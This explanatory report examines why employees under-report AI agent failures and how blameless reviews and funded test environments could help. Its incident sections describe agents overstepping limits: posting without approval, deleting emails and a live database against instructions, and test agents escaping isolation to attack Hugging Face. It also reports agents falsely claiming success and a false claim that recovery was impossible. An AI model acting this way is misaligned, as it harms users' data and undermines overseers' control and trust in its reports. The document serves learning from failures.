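# Incentives for reporting AI agent failures inside organisations

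## What is an agent failure report, and why does it depend on staff?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over several steps by using tools, accounts or other software, with limited human checking of each step. Companies use agents to write and run code, answer customers and sort email. An agent failure is any action or output that departs from what the agent's users or operators intended or permitted, whether or not harm follows. The first person to know of a failure is often the employee who set the agent its task, and that employee has to decide whether to tell anybody. An internal report is a staff member's description of the failure to others in the same organisation. Aviation, hospitals and software operations have worked for decades on the incentives that affect whether staff report failures, but employers of people who work with agents have only just started.

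The definition of failure is deliberately broad. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose terms are common in AI policy, calls an event an AI incident only if it leads to harm, and a hazard if it could plausibly lead to an incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adopt both terms. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for both harmful events and near misses. A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but didn't, either because somebody caught it or by luck. Near misses probably make up most of the events an organisation can learn from. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Whether agent failures cause harm in similar proportions is an open question.

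An internal report stays inside the organisation and is mainly used to fix what went wrong. Public disclosure tells outsiders about the failure, through a newspaper or a social media post. Whistleblowing to a regulator means reporting alleged unlawful or dangerous conduct to an authority that can act on it. Many countries protect whistleblowers from retaliation, but usually only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and an agent misfiling invoices doesn't obviously involve wrongdoing by anyone. The categories can overlap, since the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive also covers people who report breaches of EU law inside their own company. Still, most people with an agent failure to report are not whistleblowers and can't count on whistleblower protection.

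### The Meta incident of March 2026

The Information, a technology news site, first reported this incident, using internal communications and an incident report from Meta. An employee posted a technical question on an internal discussion forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent was similar to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. It posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

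A colleague acted on the answer, which contained inaccurate information, according to the news site Futurism. The colleague's action exposed sensitive company and user data to engineers who weren't authorised to see it. The exposure lasted almost two hours in most accounts, and more than two in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta rated the case SEV1, the second-highest grade on its internal scale.

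The retellings differ on who the colleague was, which any reviewer would want to know. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) identifies the colleague as the person who had asked the question, while The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* refers only to a second employee. According to Privacy Guides, an employee also told The Information that other security issues added to the incident's severity.

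Meta's spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data, and pointed out that the post was labelled as AI-generated. The colleague's reply in the thread showed that they knew they were dealing with a bot. Futurism quotes the spokesperson as saying, "The agent took no action aside from providing a response to a question." The incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had known better or done other checks.

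That last claim is probably true but incomplete. The agent took an action when it posted its answer, which the engineer who started it had not approved. Somebody had set up the tool so that it could post without asking first. The agent's advice was wrong, the colleague skipped a check, and Meta's systems allowed whatever change the colleague then made. If any one of these things had not happened, the data would probably not have been exposed. The public statement singled out the colleague, and a Meta employee who read it could reasonably conclude that the last person involved in a failure may be blamed for it.

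Ezell and colleagues offer a way to take such a chain apart. They borrow from the study of human factors in aviation, which traces an accident from organisational practice down to the individual slip, and they sort the causes of agent incidents into these groups:

- **System factors** are choices in training and design that stay the same wherever people use the agent. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter users, and the company could afterwards offer only a hypothesis about which training changes had done it.
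- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular job: how the user put the task, which tools the agent had, what information it could reach. A customer-support agent may give good advice until a cap on the number of requests shuts it out of the order history, after which it gives generic advice.
- **Cognitive errors** are breakdowns in noticing, understanding, deciding or carrying out. A coding assistant that has the job of adding payments to a website might overlook a piece of code that already exists and plan a duplicate. The label describes behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues are careful to say that it implies nothing about a human-like mind.

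At Meta, the bad advice looks like a cognitive error. The unapproved post could be a system factor (no approval step in the software around the model) or a contextual one (more access than the task needed), and according to the framework, the line between those two can blur. The incident also happened partly because a colleague trusted the post, which fits none of the groups well because the framework explains why agents go wrong.

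### What the logs hold and what only a person knows

Agents keep good records. A full activity log, as Ezell and colleagues describe it, holds the prompts, the web pages and files the model read, its written reasoning, and every tool call and its result, all with timestamps. A log is more reliable than anyone's memory for establishing which instruction the agent had when it acted. One could therefore argue that staff should not need to confess anything.

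An agent fails when it departs from what somebody intended, and its log doesn't record that intention. An agent that deletes 400 files has done its job if the user wanted them all gone, but has failed badly if the user wanted to delete only 40. The log could look the same in both cases, particularly if the user worded the instruction loosely.

The log of an agent's actions also covers only what the agent did. At Meta, the last of those actions was presumably a forum post. The damage came afterwards, from an employee using their own access. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety firm RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent had needed no privileged access, just a human to trust its output. Only that employee can explain why they trusted it and which check they would normally have made.

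A case from the month before shows how much of the context can be known to only one person. Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, described on X how an OpenClaw agent had deleted emails from her inbox after she had told it to suggest deletions and wait. Her explanation, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, was that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room, and that her instruction was lost in the process. A log would record that instruction and her three orders to stop within three minutes, but it would be less likely to record why she had trusted the agent. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the same workflow had run for weeks in a test inbox without trouble. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had also gone through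 the agent's instruction files beforehand and deleted every line she could find that told it to be proactive. She added that she might have missed one, but had not worked that part out.

Yue chose to disclose the episode in a public post. She called the episode a rookie mistake. Futurism described the post as "widely mocked", which suggests that even a director can face ridicule for being candid.

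Near misses leave the least evidence. Suppose an employee notices that an agent's draft email is addressed to the wrong client, corrects the address and sends it. The log contains a draft, an edit and a sent message, just as it would if the employee had fixed a typo. Unless the employee mentions the error, nobody else will learn that the agent confuses the two clients.

Logs also expire. Ezell and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and offered some approved customers an arrangement under which it kept nothing. They recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period when a case needs further investigation. For that to happen, somebody has to report the case. If an employee stays quiet for six weeks, investigators may therefore lose the logs as well as the employee's account.

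Agents end their work with a message about how it went, but these messages are not reliable enough to serve as failure reports. Researchers at the AI services firm Centific tested five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks and re-ran the benchmark's own grading code on the saved output (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*). Every configuration claimed success on some work that had demonstrably failed. The test shows that these claims were false, but not whether the agents had any representation of that. Using a second model to check the messages doesn't obviously help either. Sediqin and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models tried to spot such false claims, and no set-up scored above 0.65 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5.

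### Why running it again may not settle the matter

When ordinary software misbehaves, an engineer can usually reproduce the fault by repeating the steps that led to it, although a few bugs are intermittent. Agents normally vary from one run to the next, so repeating the steps may not reproduce the failure.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an agent that operates a computer using GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, with ten runs at each task. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so on roughly two tasks in five it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Newer models are also inconsistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models with release dates up to mid-2026 five times on each task. They scored consistency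 as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that always passes or always fails a task scores 1 and an agent that passes four times in five scores 0.36. Consistency was modest across the models. Over two years, accuracy had risen but overall reliability had improved only slightly.

An employee may report on Monday what the agent did, and an engineer may repeat the request on Tuesday and find that it works. This is awkward for the employee, because it is natural to conclude that they did something wrong the first time.

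The user's wording sometimes contributes to an agent's failure. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote task instructions to spell out what would count as success, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved in all three runs rose from 45% to 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share rose from 61% to 67%. So a good part of the agents' apparent unreliability came from the wording. Yet the original wording wasn't careless, because instructions that people give at work are nearly always open to more than one reading. Even with clear instructions, the GPT-5 agent still failed at least one of its three runs on 42% of the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also found that many models do noticeably worse when a request is only rephrased. A user who types "end my plan" when "cancel my subscription" would have worked has not made a mistake in the ordinary sense.

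If an organisation starts its inquiry by asking who was at fault, there will therefore often be no good answer, and it will tend to blame whoever was closest to the failure.

### Older ideas about blame

A blameless review is a structured examination of a failure that looks for causes in the system and does not discipline the people involved. Software operations adapted the practice from aviation and medicine. Its best-known statement is a 2012 essay, *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture*, by John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy. He argued that engineers who expect punishment withhold the details that would explain what happened. Rabanser and colleagues now recommend incident reporting and post-mortem analysis for agents, modelled on safety-critical industries.

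Just culture is a policy that protects people from punishment for honest mistakes while keeping sanctions for reckless or deliberate wrongdoing. The psychologist James Reason set it out in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), and David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, brought it to American hospitals with a primer in 2001. The policy depends on how the organisation separates honest mistakes from recklessness, which is harder when agents are involved. Someone who leaves an agent running over lunch may be reckless, or may be using it as intended.

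Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can admit errors or raise problems without being humiliated or punished. Edgar Schein and Warren Bennis used the term in the 1960s, and Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School gave it its present meaning for teams in a 1999 paper. She had come to the idea through a study of medication errors in hospitals. She expected the better teams to make fewer mistakes, but their recorded error rates were higher, apparently because their nurses were willing to talk about errors that nurses elsewhere kept to themselves.

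## Why do staff keep quiet about agent failures?

Staff who keep quiet about a failure usually do so because they fear what will happen to them if they speak up, or because they believe a report will change nothing (known as futility). An employer needs to know which reason applies, because a promise not to punish anyone won't persuade an employee to report if they think nobody reads the reports. Many failures also go unreported because the person who noticed the problem fixed it and got on with their work.

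### What the 2026 surveys found

GoTo, a company that sells IT and communications software, ran a survey with the research agency Workplace Intelligence between November 2025 and January 2026. They questioned 1,250 full-time knowledge workers and 1,250 IT decision-makers in ten countries, including the US, the UK, Germany, India and Brazil. The findings about blame in GoTo's *The Pulse of Work in 2026* (2026) come from the employees alone:

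- 83% worry that their employer could blame or even fire them for an AI mistake that hurts the company.
- 31% have hesitated to use AI tools because they feared blame for a mistake they didn't make.
- 31% say there is unspoken pressure to trust AI and keep quiet about its mistakes.
- 14% have reported an AI error to a manager or leader who told them to stay quiet.

The 83% figure is the one that gets quoted, sometimes wrongly. IT Brew's *How to build a strong AI culture*, for example, gives it as a share of workers and IT leaders together. The figure is also the hardest to interpret, because it would count employees who expect a mild telling-off, employees who expect to lose their jobs, and anyone who thinks blame is possible but unlikely. Worrying about blame also doesn't necessarily lead someone to hide a mistake.

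The 14% figure is more useful because it concerns something that happened. But it is a share of all employees, and GoTo doesn't say what share had ever reported an AI error. If 20% had, most of them got this response, but if 70% had, only one in five did.

WRITER, which sells a platform for AI agents, worked with the same research agency to survey 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 employees who used generative AI at work, in companies with at least 100 staff. The survey ran from 17 December 2025 to 25 January 2026. According to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*, 28% of the employees had seen an AI tool produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally because they feared retaliation. Yet 90% of the executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns about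 AI.

HRreview mistakenly places all 2,400 respondents in the UK. WRITER's announcement lists the US, the UK, Ireland, Benelux, France and Germany, while the download page for its *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) includes Australia but omits Ireland and Benelux. Mitchell (2026), in *UK firms race ahead on AI, but controls lag behind*, reports the same findings without placing every respondent in Britain. The three-in-ten figure is therefore weak evidence about British workplaces in particular.

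WRITER's breakdown by seniority also shows that half of the "employees" were managers. They presumably receive reports as well as make them, so staff who manage nobody might have answered differently.

The 30% and 90% figures may be compatible. If about 70% of employees feel safe, an executive who says that staff are comfortable is right about most of them. WRITER's methodology also doesn't mention pairing executives with their own staff, so the two groups may work at different companies. Still, executives can't easily tell whether staff are quiet because they are afraid to complain or because they have nothing to complain about.

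*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a third survey, by Movchan Agency, of people who build AI. It found that 82% had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. These are unusually large things to lose, and most people who use an agent to answer customers don't hold equity in their employer. The question was also much broader than agent failures, so the 82% would include an employee who doubted a marketing claim and let it pass.

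### Why reporting an AI error can look like resistance

People have always worried about blame at work, but with AI, many also have employers who badly want it to succeed. Peter Mahoney, GoTo's chief commercial officer, told IT Brew that companies want to look forward-thinking, so employees feel pressure to support the idea that AI is delivering results.

That pressure can be strong. Of the executives WRITER surveyed, 60% planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI, and 77% said that people who refuse to become proficient won't be considered for promotion or leadership roles. WRITER also found that 29% of employees admitted to "sabotaging" their company's AI strategy, which it defines to include refusing to use AI. By that standard, an employee who stops using an agent because it keeps making mistakes would count as sabotaging the strategy. Someone who reports an agent's failure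 might reasonably worry about seeming unable to use it.

GoTo's results are consistent with this. Six in ten of its employees feel pressure to use AI to boost their productivity, and nearly half say AI use counts in their performance reviews. Forty-two percent would rather risk making mistakes with AI than seem slow or replaceable.

Employees who hide their use of AI can't report an agent's failure without revealing that they were using one. HRreview's *UK workers ‘hide AI use and fear its social implications’* describes a poll of more than 1,500 British workers, a third of whom did not tell bosses or senior colleagues that they used AI. Only 13% discussed it openly with senior staff, and about one in four thought co-workers would question their ability if they admitted it.

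Some leaders also fear failure or criticism. MIT Technology Review Insights surveyed 500 business leaders, according to beSpacific's *Creating psychological safety in the AI era*. InvestyWise's *Infosys Report Highlights Psychological Safety’s Role in AI Success* reports that about 22% had hesitated to lead or suggest an AI project for this reason.

Some evidence points the other way. An employee who can blame the agent may find it easier to report a failure than to admit an ordinary mistake. In GoTo's survey, 26% felt it was safer to blame AI than to admit an error, and 17% had blamed AI for their own mistake. So an organisation that makes it easy to report agent failures should expect some reports to blame agents for human mistakes.

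### How much weight can these surveys bear?

The surveys are decent evidence that many office workers worry about blame for AI mistakes, but poor evidence of how many failures go unreported, because none of them compared what staff reported with what had gone wrong.

The surveys also mostly concern AI in general rather than agents. Someone who pastes a chatbot's invented statistic into a slide has made an AI mistake, but no agent was involved. In WRITER's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), only 52% of the employees were already using agents. WRITER deliberately recruited non-technical staff, so the survey leaves out software engineers, who hand a great deal of work to agents. Both surveys finished before the Meta incident of March 2026.

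WRITER and GoTo, which paid for the surveys, both sell AI tools. WRITER's article on its findings moves from the problems to WRITER's product, and cites an average return of 333% for customers. GoTo recommends better AI tools. Workplace Intelligence ran both surveys, so they are not independent of each other. On the agency's website, Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* of the WRITER project quotes a client praising the agency's ability to "plug into the zeitgeist" over multiple campaigns. The sponsors had a reason to choose questions that would produce alarming numbers, though this doesn't mean that anyone made the numbers up.

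Behavioural evidence is scarcer and more modest. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers gave an initial answer to a task and could then switch to an AI recommendation. Workers switched in about 30.5% of cases in the control group, but in 26.2% when HR evaluators could see their reliance on AI, a relative drop of about 14%. The workers knew that the evaluators had been told to consider only expected accuracy, so they had no obvious reason to hide good use of AI. The paper attributes the effect to a worry that relying on AI signals a lack of confidence in one's own judgement. Participants thought that this confidence was the most important trait to show in AI-assisted work, ahead of effort and skill.

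The experiment shows that people change what they do at work to avoid looking dependent on AI, even when that dependence doesn't matter under the official rules. It did not test failure reporting, but the effect might well be larger there, because a failure report reveals that someone relied on an agent that failed. Still, the shift was only 4.3 percentage points, so a worry shared by something like 83% of people can have a small effect on what they do.

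Better survey evidence may be coming. AIWI, a non-profit that works on protections for people employed in AI, has opened an anonymous survey asking staff at six AI developers about barriers to speaking up, and has promised a report. The ethics board at Coventry University approved the questions. AIWI has a cause to promote, and staff at AI developers are not typical employees, but AIWI does not sell software to their employers.

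### Fear and futility

Research on silence at work is much older than AI agents. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken of New York University coined the term "organisational silence" for the widespread withholding of information about problems. In *Sounds of Silence*, a short summary of their work, they say that employees tend to believe both that speaking up would bring repercussions and that it wouldn't make a difference. They cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

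Morrison and Milliken also found that 85% of the working MBA students they interviewed had felt unable to raise a concern at work. Their 2003 study with Patricia Hewlin reports the same figure from interviews with 40 full-time employees, according to Institute for PR's *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*. That would be 34 people, which is enough to show that silence is common among people who aren't in any particular trouble, but too few to support a precise percentage.

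Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, point out that silence can be sensible for the employee. It damages the organisation's ability to correct errors, but employees who speak up take a personal risk while the organisation gets most of the benefit. If a manager reacts badly, it can become hard for the employee to keep working there.

*Call on AI Companies*, a campaign text that asks developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, says that employees suspect a report would be ineffective or would make their working lives harder. One insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another did not know the company's procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. These accounts come from people who chose to talk to campaigners, so they can't show how common the view is, but they do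 show that employees who don't expect to be fired can still fear lesser consequences, for example being left off the next interesting project.

The belief that reporting is pointless may be easier to justify for agent failures than for most workplace problems. Most employers rent the underlying model from another company and can't retrain it, so an employee could reasonably think their manager can't do anything about its odd behaviour. Often this will be wrong, because the employer controls the agent's permissions, its instructions and whether a person has to approve its actions. But the employee may not know that, and won't find out if nobody replies to their reports.

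An anonymous reporting channel is a rough test of whether staff keep quiet out of fear or because they think reporting is futile. The channel should receive many reports if staff are afraid, but fairly few if they think reporting is futile, since anonymity doesn't make a report any more likely to lead to a fix. The test works badly for agents because the agent's log usually identifies the account that started the task, so staff may not believe that a report about it is anonymous.

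### Unspoken rules

Some silence doesn't involve a fresh judgement about risk. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. They began with interviews at a large corporation, where people held back even suggestions that would have helped the company, and then used surveys to see whether the same beliefs were common elsewhere. Five of them helped to explain silence, as a reader's notes on the paper, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), summarise. Each of the five could apply to an agent failure:

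- **Criticising a thing means criticising its owner.** If the head of operations chose the agent, a complaint about the agent sounds like a complaint about the head of operations.
- **You need solid data or a solution before you speak.** An employee often has neither, especially when the failure won't repeat on demand.
- **Don't go over the boss's head.** This is awkward when the boss told the employee to use the agent, and the people who could fix it work in IT.
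- **Don't embarrass the boss.** A manager who has just told a meeting how much time the agent saves won't enjoy hearing about the failure in that meeting.
- **Speaking up has bad consequences for your career.**

The second rule probably does the most harm here. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an earlier survey of staff at leading AI developers found that roughly half lacked confidence in their ability to judge whether something they had observed was a serious cause for concern. A payroll clerk who gets a strange result from an agent is unlikely to be more confident than people who work on AI for a living. This doubt is different from fear or a sense of futility, and an organisation could reduce it with little effort by saying that it wants reports from people who aren't sure.

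Unspoken rules also limit the effect of a new policy. Employees who believe that complaints harm careers, but have never tested that belief, have little reason to drop it when the organisation announces that complaints are welcome.

### Fixing it and moving on

Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson studied how hospital nurses deal with small failures that interrupt their work, such as missing supplies. A nurse who runs out of clean linen might borrow some from the next ward. The patient gets a clean bed, but the next ward is now short, and nobody who could change the linen delivery hears about the problem. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) draws on this research to argue that solving a problem on the front line can get work going again without fixing the cause, so the organisation learns nothing.

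The nurse in this example keeps quiet because she has a patient waiting, not because she is afraid. She may have no opinion on whether management listens. Hospitals also tend to praise nurses for coping without making a fuss, which hides the problem.

Working with AI involves a lot of this sort of coping. In GoTo's survey, 76% of employees said that AI tools often produce output that needs revision. The survey also found that 59% had to review AI-generated work from colleagues or direct reports, and 79% of those reviewers regularly received output that was poor or contained errors. When correcting an agent is routine, an error that could have done real damage doesn't stand out. The employee in the earlier example who corrected the address on an agent's email to the wrong client probably thought of it as editing.

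*Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* argues that people may be less willing to tell stories about their work once those stories will be stored under their names. The anthropologist Julian Orr found that photocopier technicians told each other about difficult repairs, and that their stories carried details the manuals left out. A company that wants AI systems to learn from such stories has to turn them into dated, lasting records of who did what. The paper doesn't test whether this discourages people from sharing, but it's plausible, because admitting over lunch that you ran an agent on the wrong folder is much easier than typing it into a form.

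### A simple model of the decision

The model below is only an illustration. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that an agent has failed, only the employee who was using it has noticed, and the employee considers nothing except their own interests. They report the failure when

*bL* + *t* − *v* < *d*(*L* + *H*)

The left side is what an employee expects to lose by reporting a failure. Here *b* is the chance that the report brings blame, *L* is the career loss if it does, *t* is the effort of making the report, and *v* is the employee's personal gain from a fix. The right side is what the employee expects to lose by staying silent, where *d* is the chance that somebody discovers the failure anyway. If that happens, the employee suffers *L* plus a penalty *H* for having concealed it.

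In the first row of the table, *L* = 100, *H* = 50, *t* = 2, *v* = 1, *b* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.1. The employee's expected loss is 0.3 × 100 + 2 − 1 = 31 from reporting and 0.1 × (100 + 50) = 15 from silence, so the employee keeps quiet. Each later row changes only one of these values.

| Change | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 15 | Silence |
| Blame less likely (*b* = 0.1) | 11 | 15 | Report |
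| Discovery more likely (*d* = 0.3) | 31 | 45 | Report |
| Less at stake, as in a test (*L* = 10) | 4 | 6 | Report |
| Harsher punishment (*L* = 200) | 61 | 25 | Silence |

In the last row, a manager tries to prevent agent failures by punishing the people involved more harshly. Doubling the career loss adds 10 to the total loss from staying silent and 30 to the total loss from reporting, so the gap in favour of silence grows from 16 to 36. Harsher punishment might still make people more careful, which the model doesn't cover, but it makes them less likely to admit the failures that remain.

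This result depends on *b* being larger than *d*. If an employee is more likely to be blamed for a failure when they hide it than when they report it, harsher punishment favours reporting. Some agent failures are like this because nobody could keep them quiet. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes one at an American electronics company, where a marketing employee's badly worded prompt led an AI tool to list a flagship device at an 85% discount, and more than 700 customers placed orders in three hours. But *d* is low for the failures that an organisation can only learn about from staff.

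Punishing concealment is a fairly weak tool for the same reason. With the other starting values unchanged, *H* would have to rise from 50 to more than 210 before the employee chose to report. Lowering *b* to below 0.14 or raising *d* to above about 0.21 would have the same effect.

The model can also represent the insider who expected subtle consequences. If the career loss is only 20 but nearly certain (*b* = 0.9), the employee expects to lose 19 by reporting and 7 by staying silent, so they keep quiet even though nobody would be fired. A company that has never dismissed anyone for a report could therefore still receive none.

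Futility lowers *v*, which falls to zero if the employee thinks that a report won't lead to a fix. This hardly matters in the starting case, because fear accounts for 30 of the 31 points, but it matters a lot for near misses. Suppose that an amnesty has removed all fear of blame (*b* = 0) and that nobody will ever discover the near miss (*d* = 0). The employee then weighs only effort against benefit, and with *t* = 2 and *v* = 1 they still don't report, so the amnesty alone doesn't change their decision. They would report if the form took a quarter of the effort, or if they had seen earlier reports lead to fixes that made their own work easier.

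Many real employees, unlike the one in the model, would report a failure that could hurt a customer even if doing so left them worse off, because their conscience would bother them otherwise. The model has no term for harm to others, so a misfiled invoice and a wrong drug dose count the same. It also leaves out loyalty, which may lead employees to speak up for the company's sake or keep quiet to protect the colleague who set up the agent.

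People also don't know *b* or *d*, and Detert and Edmondson's work suggests that many never try to estimate either. They rely on common beliefs about what happens to people who complain. A company could therefore cut the true chance of blame to almost nothing and see no increase in reports for months, until staff had watched a few colleagues report something without suffering for it.

Finally, the model ends at the first report, but the manager who receives it must also decide whether to pass it on. Managers disagree about who should be held responsible for an AI error, so a manager who receives a report can't be sure of avoiding blame. According to Mitchell, six in ten of the leaders in WRITER's survey said that a senior executive would lose their job if an agent error caused serious damage. A manager who passes the report upwards may have more to lose than the employee who wrote it. Some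 of the 14% in GoTo's survey may have reported to a manager in this position.

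## What does a funded test environment change?

A test environment is a separate copy or simulation of live systems where an agent can fail without real consequences. An employee who reports a failure there loses much less, because the employer expects failures in a test, nobody outside gets hurt, and the tester's job is to find them. In the model above, cutting the career loss from 100 to 10 was enough to make the employee report the failure instead of staying silent.

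Testing can reverse the usual incentive not to report failures, since a tester who spends a month with an agent and reports nothing may look as if they haven't tried. Some testers might pad their reports with trivial failures, but those are easier to deal with than failures nobody reports.

People can also undo the damage an agent does in a test environment, and an employee who can quickly restore the system has less to explain when reporting a failure. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* sorts agents' actions by how easily people can reverse them. It counts deleting data, moving money and sending messages as irreversible, but anything an agent does in a test environment as reversible.

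The funding matters partly because staff don't believe announcements. McKinsey's *Have you made it safe to fail?*, a book excerpt that predates AI agents, observes that many companies have become good at saying it's safe to fail, but that saying so isn't enough for most people. A budget is more convincing because a manager who has paid for a place to find failures can't easily act surprised when staff find some.

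### What the money has to buy

Suppose an online shop wants an agent that reads customers' messages and issues refunds. Its test budget would need to cover more than a second copy of the software:

- **Realistic data that isn't sensitive.** Invented customers should be as confusing as real ones, and there should be enough of them. Summer Yue's email agent gave no trouble in a test inbox but failed in her much larger real one.
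- **Separate credentials.** The agent's passwords and keys should open only the test systems.
- **Complete logs**, stored where the agent can't change them.
- **A way to reset.** Testers need to return everything to its starting point so that they can repeat the same case many times.
- **Planted faults**, such as a duplicate order or a customer's email with a hidden instruction to the agent. These let the shop measure its reporting rate, the share of failures that staff report. If planted faults cause 20 failures and reviewers report 12, the rate is 60%. Nobody can do this sum for live work, where the true number of failures is unknown. The live rate is probably lower, because people in a test are looking for trouble.
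- **Staff time to investigate.**

A budget is most likely to leave out staff time. The computing can be fairly easy to arrange. McKinsey describes a consumer-goods company that moved its software to the cloud so that developers could set up realistic test environments themselves and run thousands of automated tests. Investigating failures is slower. In a hypothetical week, the refund agent handles 500 test cases and fails on 8% of them. At 45 minutes each, those 40 failures take 30 hours to investigate, which is most of one person's week. If nobody has those hours, the reports pile up unread and testers learn that reporting is pointless.

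Partnership on AI warns that automated monitoring of agents can cost about as much as running them, which is already expensive.

### One agent, four stages

The shop shouldn't move the refund agent straight from the test environment to full control of refunds. It can widen the agent's powers in stages, and each stage produces different evidence about failures. (The sums of money below are invented.)

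In simulation, the agent deals with invented customers and a fake payment system. Testers run every case several times because consistent success often matters more than an agent's best performance, as *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out. The agent fails often at this stage, and testers can reword a request to see what triggers the failures. The team that built the agent can propose moving it to the next stage, but the head of customer service should decide, since that department will have to deal with the wrong refunds.

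The agent then **runs beside human staff without power to act**. It reads the same live messages as the clerks and records the refund it would give, but cannot access payments. The clerks decide each case without seeing its answer, and software lists the disagreements. This can reveal the agent's failures without anyone having to admit them. But some disagreements will be the clerks' mistakes, so managers should promise beforehand not to use the comparison to rate clerks. Otherwise clerks will have a reason to explain disagreements away. The heads of customer service and finance could decide together on the next step, because it involves real money.

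With **limited live permissions**, the agent can refund up to £20 per order and £500 per day. Finance has accepted in advance that the agent could wrongly pay out the full £500 in a day. The shop now sees failures that no simulation would produce, including the ones that customers spot first. The shop also depends on staff again to report the bad refunds they notice.

Widening the agent's permissions exposes rarer failures, and clerks who check fewer refunds will notice a smaller share of those failures. A senior manager who answers for the losses should approve each increase in permissions. Moving the agent back a stage should be easier than moving it forward, and any clerk should be able to pause it. A new version of the underlying model would justify another period of working alongside the human staff.

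How long a stage should last depends on how quickly mistakes show up. Reid and colleagues note that software errors surface quickly, whereas legal work needs a qualified person to check it. A customer who never received a refund might complain three weeks later, so a one-week trial would miss the complaint.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, which lets customers make software by describing what they want in plain language. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

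SaaStr's account lists eleven warnings in capital letters during periods when the agent was supposed to change nothing. The agent also produced a message saying that recovery was impossible, but Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025).

The preview and live versions of the app used the same database, which the SaaStr team had never suspected. The warnings couldn't prevent the deletion because they were only text, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete live records. Someone in Lemkin's position could reasonably believe they were experimenting and then have to explain a live failure.

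Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible." NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and a review of what had happened. Masad attributed the deletion to Replit's own set-up, whereas Meta's spokesperson in 2026 pointed to the engineer who had trusted the agent. Lemkin was a customer and a founder, so he had no manager to fear when he complained. An employee who had lost the same records might have said less.

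Within 72 hours, Masad announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better tools for restoring data, and a mode for planning changes with the agent without letting it make any. The separation was still in beta when Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reported on it, and was due to reach all users within weeks. Some older apps copied from other apps kept sharing a database with the original until Replit shut down the shared databases in June 2026.

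According to Replit's documentation, the agent can no longer modify the live database. It can view live data through a read-only copy, and users can test an update on a temporary copy of the live system before they approve it. Some risk remains because the agent's changes to the structure of the test database carry over to the live one when the user publishes. If the agent has renamed a table and the user doesn't confirm the rename when asked, the table's data is lost, though the user sees a warning first.

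SaaStr concluded that agents should start with minimal permissions and get more as they prove reliable. It also doubted that the planning mode would enforce a real freeze on changes.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran the tests in isolated virtual computers and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The isolation failed, and between 11 and 13 July agents from the tests attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets.

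According to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents ran code on 41 of the servers that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained a limited amount of internal data, as well as passwords and keys for live systems. Agents later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was at risk. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

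OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the response came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but does not give a sum. The company shut down the model mainly responsible, paused some training of its newest models and moved staff to security and safety work.

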